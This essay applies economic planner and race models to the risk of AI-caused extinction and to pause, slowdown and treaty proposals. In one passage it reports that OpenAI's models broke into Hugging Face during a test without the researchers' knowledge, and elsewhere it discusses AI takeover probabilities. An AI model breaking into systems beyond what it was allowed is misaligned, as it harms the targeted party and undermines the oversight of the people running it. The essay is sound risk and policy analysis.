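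The planner's decision depends on the probability assigned to each step, not only on the overall risk. To match the superforecasters' 0.38%, Growiec and Prettner assume a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 10% chance that it then takes over, and a 10% chance of each kind of failure, which makes the risk after a takeover 19%. With an 80% chance of arrival, a 50% chance of takeover and a 0.5% chance of each failure, the overall risk would be almost the same, at 0.4%, but the risk after a takeover would be only 1%. At γ = 2 on Jones's scale, the planner would accept a 1% risk but refuse a 19% risk.

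### From a century to a year

Jones's model with an off switch needs a yearly hazard instead of a total. If the hazard h is constant, the probability P of a catastrophe within T years is 1 − e^(−hT), and therefore

h = −log(1 − P)/T.

The table converts several estimates, using the period from 2026 through 2100 for forecasts that run to 2100. Only the Metaculus and Hinton figures are about extinction or something close to it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Hinton as calling a 10% chance within a decade not unreasonable.

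| Estimate | Total risk | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| FRI superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Metaculus, AI's contribution by 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| FRI experts, by 2100 | 5% | 0.07% |
| FRI experts, by 2100 if progress is rapid | 10% | 0.14% |
| Hinton, within a decade | 10% | 1.05% |

The table omits the AI Impacts median because the survey's main question sets no date. A 10% risk is 0.11% a year if spread over a century and 1.05% a year if spread over ten years. According to its FAQ on survey methods, AI Impacts randomly assigns some respondents a version of the question limited to a hundred years. All three versions had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023, so respondents apparently either expected most of the danger within a century or paid little attention to the date.

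In Houlden's version of the model, with AI growth of 10% a year and ordinary growth of 2%, the planner refuses to start AI once the yearly hazard reaches 1.14% under log utility or 0.62% at γ = 2. The FRI and Metaculus averages are far below both limits. Hinton's figure lies between the two limits, so a planner with log utility would narrowly accept the risk and one with γ = 2 would refuse it.

But an average over 75 years can hide a higher risk in the early years. The FRI experts' answers for rapid progress imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. If all of a 5% risk fell in the first five years of transformative AI, the hazard would be about 1% a year in that period, and the planner with γ = 2 would refuse it too.

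The timing of the risk also matters for the single gamble. At Jones's discount rate of 2%, a 5% risk spread evenly until 2100 is about as bad for the planner as a 2.6% risk today, if each year is equally good. Using a forecast of the risk by 2100 in the formula for a one-off risk, without discounting it, therefore makes AI look more dangerous than the forecast implies.

These panels all gave their estimates before the events of summer 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. In September, the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to insider.gr. The break-in is evidence about how well developers control their systems, but it is hard to say how much it should change an estimate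 of extinction risk.

### Modest and explosive growth

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Even if growth stayed that much higher for ever, the risk worth taking in Jones's single gamble would be only 0.5% under log utility and 0.13% at γ = 2.

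Acemoglu, however, estimates what AI will do over a decade in which it takes over a limited share of tasks. Growiec and Prettner place his view in the branch of their tree where transformative AI does not arrive. His view is therefore a reason to doubt that full automation is near, but it provides little evidence about how fast a fully automated economy would grow.

In Growiec and Prettner's own model, output needs both hardware, which does physical work, and software, which supplies the instructions. Once machines can do all cognitive work,

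Y = F(αK, A(hN + ψχK)),

where Y is output, K is capital and A is technology. The term hN is the cognitive work of N people with average skill h (here not the hazard), and ψχK is the work of computers, which grows with the stock of capital. When there is enough capital per person, the people's part becomes negligible. Output is then proportional to capital, so the economy can grow as fast as it can build computers and robots.

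If some tasks still need people, however, those tasks can limit growth. Suppose output requires ten tasks in fixed proportions and people spend equal time on each. If machines take over nine of them at no cost and everyone moves to the tenth, output rises tenfold, but further growth depends on how quickly people get better at the tenth task.

Even a tenfold rise over thirty years is a lot of growth, at about 8% a year. If growth then returned to 2%, Jones's planner would accept an extinction risk of 4.1% at γ = 2, compared with 4.9% if growth were 10% forever. Under log utility, she would accept 15%, compared with 36%. Whether growth becomes explosive therefore matters much more to a planner with log utility.

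AI research may speed growth up further, because AI can improve the technology that does the research. Growiec and Prettner cite Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), among others, for this feedback. In simple models of it, the growth rate of AI technology, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ measures how much more research better AI can do and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If λ is larger than β by 0.2, each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite after about eight times the length of the first doubling. If λ is smaller by 0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

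Taking the infinity literally would be a mistake. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth has slowed greatly since then.

The evidence from 2026 does little to settle the dispute about growth. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the start of the era of artificial general intelligence, but Growiec and Prettner wrote in April that transformative economic effects were still to come. Both sides of the dispute predict ordinary growth while people still do some essential tasks, so ordinary growth today is only weak evidence against explosive growth later.

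Forecasts of automation are more relevant, but they conflict. Respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. If it reflects slow adoption, the growth that would justify the planner's risk could come decades after the danger.

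### Build or forgo

The final table applies the single gamble to extinction risks of 1%, 5% and 20%. The first three rows use Jones's assumptions, and the last uses Growiec and Prettner's main case, which has γ = 1.5 and utility of zero at about $1 a year. The verdicts assume AI growth of 10% a year. The cells also list any growth rates between 5% and 30% that would change the verdict.

| Setting | Break-even risk at 5%, 10% and 30% growth | Risk of 1% | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
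|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility | 18%, 36%, 67% | Build | Build | Build (forgo if growth is below 5.5%) |
| γ = 2 | 3.2%, 4.9%, 6.3% | Build | Forgo (build if growth is above 10.7%) | Forgo |
| γ = 2, death rate halved | 28%, 29%, 30% | Build | Build | Build |
| Growiec and Prettner's scale | 0.11%, 0.18%, 0.28% | Forgo | Forgo | Forgo |

Ten of the twelve verdicts are the same for any growth rate between 5% and 30%. At a risk of 5%, a sixfold increase in growth only doubles what the planner with γ = 2 will accept. With growth fixed at 10%, switching from Growiec and Prettner's scale to log utility raises the acceptable risk 200-fold.

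If a year of life is instead worth six years' consumption and γ is still 1.5, the planner in the last row builds transformative AI when the risk is 1% or 5% and forgoes it when the risk is 20%. This holds at all three growth rates.

The rough estimate of 2% to 2.5% for extinction after rapid progress would lead the planner to build in the first three rows. But at γ = 2, Jones's later way of discounting lowers the planner's limit to about 2.2%, within that range. The survey mean of 18% is above her limit under either method, even if half of it represents outcomes that people survive.

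The third row assumes that AI, and nothing else, would double the human lifespan. Even eight extra years of life would raise the limit at γ = 2 and 10% growth to 8.5%, which is higher than the limit at 30% growth without longer lives.

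## Arguments for slowing down compared with never building

At an extinction risk of 10%, Jones's planner never builds transformative AI if γ is 2, but builds it at once if her utility is logarithmic. The best-known proposals for restraint fall between these two choices. Their supporters want developers to slow down, stop until they can show that AI is safe, or build only narrower systems. Unlike the planner, these supporters must also persuade or compel rivals who would rather keep going.

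### What the proposals ask for

The mildest request came in July 2026, when 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reprints its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

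Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter and then went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but he does not want companies to stop training models.

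In November he also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day period. It has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute introduced in October 2025, calls for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories.

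The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wants a treaty to halt AI development. Under its draft agreement of November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and prohibit dangerous research. People could keep using today's AI, and the halt would last until development could resume without catastrophic risk.

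Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, comes closest to arguing that transformative AI should never be built. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* opposes building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would cap the computing power that developers may use and have them build AI tools that lack at least one of these three properties.

| Proposal | Must safety research succeed? | What someone has to enforce | What ends the restraint |
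|---|---|---|---|
| Slower pace (Amodei) | Yes, within a year or two | Waiting periods and safety standards at leading companies | Adequate safeguards for each new model |
| Conditional ban (Statement on Superintelligence) | Yes, at some point | A ban on superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Treaty (MIRI) | Yes, possibly after a long time | Worldwide limits on chips, training and research | The ability to continue without catastrophic risk |
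| Narrower AI (Aguirre) | No | Lasting limits on computing power and on autonomous general systems | A decision to allow such systems |

Models with bounded utility support Aguirre's proposal most strongly, provided that narrower AI delivers substantial growth. Suppose narrower AI raised growth from 2% to 5% a year. At γ = 2, the risk worth taking to reach 10% growth with transformative AI would then fall from 4.9% to 1.7%. Under log utility, it would fall only from 36% to 23%. The better narrower AI is, the less a planner gives up by not building transformative AI, but better narrower AI may also make it easier for someone else to build it.

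### How quickly safety must improve

People can agree on a slowdown without agreeing on the curvature of utility. Suppose the extinction risk is 10% and the economy would grow 10% a year with AI, as in Jones's main case. A planner with log utility would wait two years if that lowered the risk to 8.9% or less. A planner with γ = 2 would wait even if the risk stayed the same, because she doesn't want to build at that risk. At a 3% risk, both would build today, but both would wait two years if that lowered the risk to 1.6%.

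However, slowing down requires more confidence in safety research than never building does. The planner will build AI after the delay only if the risk has fallen below the level she accepts by then. The next table shows how fast the risk must fall each year at γ = 2, given that she accepts less risk as people get richer.

| Initial risk | One-year delay | Two years | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
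| 10% | 52% | 32% | 9% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 76% | 52% | 15% | 9% |
| 90% | 95% | 77% | 27% | 15% |

The last row matters because experts disagree, according to Nate Soares of MIRI (quoted by thezvi), over whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2% to 20% or more than 90%. Someone who holds the higher estimate would need a research breakthrough to justify building after only a year or two. A planner who never builds AI doesn't need a breakthrough, but she has to believe that the risk will stay too high.

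Amodei is optimistic mainly because researchers now have useful models to study. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He says current models provide almost endless evidence about how AI goes wrong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He believes careful developers can make the risks "very small", and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

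His point about dice is a fair criticism of any model with a fixed δ. But a planner who controls the risk still has to know how low she can get it, and she can't learn that just from knowing that people's choices affect it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He expects the work to take many years.

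He also estimates how much time Amodei's measures would gain. Waiting periods of 60 to 90 days, applied to every new model from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day period would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Postponing one training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they fall far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

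Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's plan for slowing AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström would stop the car rather than slow it. Slowing down is of little use if the driver sees no better at lower speed, but it helps if researchers can recognise a dangerous system before anyone depends on it. Amodei and his critics disagree about whether researchers can do this.

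The extra time also has to be used for safety work. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes a wish list that includes better methods for seeing what happens inside AI models, independent audits, stronger controls and preparation for engineered diseases. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to add more than 100, according to Diario TI. These staffing changes are evidence of effort but don't yet show that the risk is lower.

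### How a halt ends

A halt amounts to never building unless it has an end condition that developers could meet. The New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for AI companies to work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of their race. This condition is loose, because safety research could outpace capabilities for a year and still leave the risk far too high.

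The Statement's first condition, scientific consensus, could take a very long time to reach. The latest AI Impacts survey found that researchers still disagree widely about the risk. The second condition is public support rather than a level of risk, so the public might reject AI at a risk the planner would accept, or welcome it at one she would refuse. Someone who thinks taking such a risk requires people's consent will see this as an advantage of the Statement.

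The next table shows the welfare gain from AI after a slow exit from the halt, as a share of the gain from building safe AI today. It assumes that the exit has the same chance of happening each year, and that AI is safe when the halt ends.

| Average length of the halt | Log utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 83% | 71% |
| 25 years | 67% | 50% |
| 100 years | 33% | 20% |
| No exit | 0% | 0% |

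A halt that lasts a century on average is therefore much closer to never building transformative AI than to slowing down, whatever its supporters intend. At γ = 2, the whole gain is only about 5% of welfare, so the planner would not give up much to avoid this loss.

A voluntary pause can also end too easily. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic's postponed training run, points out that nobody outside the company can check either the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic has met the condition for ending the pause.

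### How long enforcement must last

A two-year slowdown requires compliance for only two years, while never building transformative AI requires it forever. If a ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails is 2% over two years, 18% over twenty and 63% over a century.

Suppose that whoever breaks the ban builds AI in secret, with a 30% risk of extinction. At Jones's discount rate, a permanent ban with a 1% chance of failing each year then loses about 10% of the future's value in expectation. Building AI openly today at a 10% risk of extinction loses as much but brings much more of the benefit. If the ban's yearly chance of failure is only 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 1.4%. A planner who can't enforce a ban almost perfectly is therefore choosing between building AI and risking that someone else builds it later under worse conditions.

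Enforcement may also get harder with time. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a dangerous system every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one after 17 years. A lasting ban would therefore have to restrict research as well as hardware, which is why MIRI's draft covers both. A short slowdown can probably rely on the fact that only a few companies have enough chips.

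Governments can already stop individual AI products. In 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls (Fortune, 2026). Checking what a foreign developer does inside its data centres is much harder. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* contrasts limits on AI with the arms treaties that capped missile numbers. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions. A treaty could therefore limit chips, which inspectors can count, more easily than the rate at which AI improves itself.

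### What a delay costs

The strongest moral objection to slowing down is that people die while they wait. Häggström quotes Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI could have prevented all of them, a year's delay would let about 0.8% of humanity die, so for people now alive the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the extinction risk by more than 0.8 percentage points.

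This standard is demanding, but less so than in Bostrom's simple timing model, where 2.5% of people die each year. In reality, most people are young enough that far fewer die in the first years of a delay. Delay would also lose fewer lives if AI would prevent only some deaths, or if narrower systems could find the same cures.

Some opponents of a pause say that a government that blocks a cure harms the patients who would have received it. Others reply that the disease harms those patients, not the government, and that failing to help is less serious than doing harm. The planner counts a death from delay the same as a death caused by AI, so someone who thinks causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them should accept less risk than she does.

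A halt may also make later progress more abrupt. If developers stopped training larger models for five years while the world's stock of AI chips doubled annually, they would have 32 times as much computing power when they resumed. They might then complete in months stages of development that would otherwise have taken years, leaving little time to study the problems at each stage. If five years of safety research halved the risk but the jump in capabilities doubled it, the risk would be the same as without the halt.

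This objection is strongest against a short ban on training that does not limit chip production. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train larger models, and a treaty could limit chip production too. A slowdown with waiting periods leaves less unused hardware because training continues.

### When careful developers fall behind

A slowdown by one company can increase the overall risk if a less careful rival overtakes it. Suppose a careful developer's AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, a careless rival's has a 20% chance, and the rival has a 10% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is then 6.5%. If the careful developer slows down and lowers its own risk to 3%, the overall risk falls only if the rival's chance of finishing first stays below about 21%.

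Amodei wants to slow AI development without letting China overtake the United States, and supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China raced ahead regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. Both think losing would be dangerous, but Lifland thinks the US lead is far too short for the remaining safety work.

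Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that agree they need to slow down but would lose too much by doing it alone. Whether they face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much they would gain by winning the race.

Suppose each of two countries has a welfare of 1 without AI. If one country builds it alone, the risk of extinction is 10%. If they survive, the builder's welfare rises by either 20% or 5%, and the other's falls by 20%. If both race, the risk is 15% and each is equally likely to win.

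| Choice | Expected welfare if winning adds 20% | Expected welfare if winning adds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 1 | 1 |
| Build while the other refrains | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| Refrain while the other builds | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both race | 0.85 | 0.79 |

With a gain of 20%, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building no matter what the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had refrained. With a gain of 5%, about what 10% growth is worth to Jones's planner at γ = 2, each country prefers to refrain if it trusts the other to do the same. Reliable inspections might then be enough to prevent a race. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement also needs penalties, because a country that knows its rival is refraining still wants to build.

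Bounded utility therefore makes restraint easier to agree on, but only if leaders value the prize as the planner does. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". A leader who believes that may value winning at far more than 5%.

### How a race erodes safety

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how far competitors will cut safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI is safe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − b, where b measures the enmity between the teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets zero.

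Suppose there are two teams, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. It does so if

s − Δ > (1 − b) × s,

or when s is above Δ/b. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most Δ/b, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as b. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (b = 1), the chance of disaster is 80%. If b is 0.4, it is 50%, and if b is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

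More teams make the race more dangerous because the two front-runners are then likely to be closer together. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information can increase the danger. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, and b is 1. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the risk of disaster is 70%. If each team knows both capabilities, the risk averages 80%, because the leader often discovers that its rival is close behind. With five teams, the risk is 88% without this information and averages 90% with it. Openness about progress may therefore encourage racing unless the teams have an agreement and use the information to check compliance.

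A planner in this model would choose full safety, since precautions would only slow her down. The model shows how competition creates risk, but it can't show whether racers would build an AI that Jones's planner would forgo, because no team can choose not to build.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, adds a race to Jones's model with an off switch. Two teams choose how long to run AI, which brings 10% growth and a 1% extinction hazard each year. The loser gets 70% of the winner's consumption. The leader has a head start equivalent to 1.8 years of AI use and must run AI long enough that the follower no longer wants to overtake. In Currie's solution under log utility, AI runs for about 139 years, compared with 40 under a social planner. Welfare in the race is 4.9, which is lower than both the 6 without AI and the 6.7 under the planner.

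His formula omits part of the follower's incentive, because a follower who runs AI for longer also gains the extra growth. Under his rules, the follower overtakes if

e^(−hΔ) × u(c · e^(gΔ)) > u(0.7c),

where c is the leader's consumption and Δ is now the head start in years. The left side is the value of winning after the extra danger, and the right side is the value of losing. Correcting for this makes the race considerably worse.

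| Utility and yearly hazard | Planner: years of AI, total risk | Race: years of AI, total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Log utility, 1% | 40 years, 33% | 239 years, 91% |
| Log utility, 2% | None | 90 years, 83% |
| γ = 2, 1% | 4.5 years, 4.4% | 16 years, 15% |
| γ = 2, 2% | None | 9 years, 17% |

At a hazard of 2% the planner never starts, but the two teams still race, because each compares winning with losing rather than with a world where nobody has AI. The race ends sooner at γ = 2 because people who have become rich gain less from taking the winner's share. Longer races also satisfy Currie's definition of an equilibrium, so the outcomes reported here are the safest his rules allow. The log-utility figures depend on implausible levels of consumption. In all four cases one team wins even if neither uses AI, so the model can't represent a treaty under which both refrain.

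In Currie's model, if the loser got 90% of the winner's consumption instead of 70%, the race in the last row would end after about two years, with a total risk of 4%. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to encourage a mutual deal. In the model, promising the follower a larger share of the gains would also reduce its reason to race, so the leader could run AI for less time without being overtaken.
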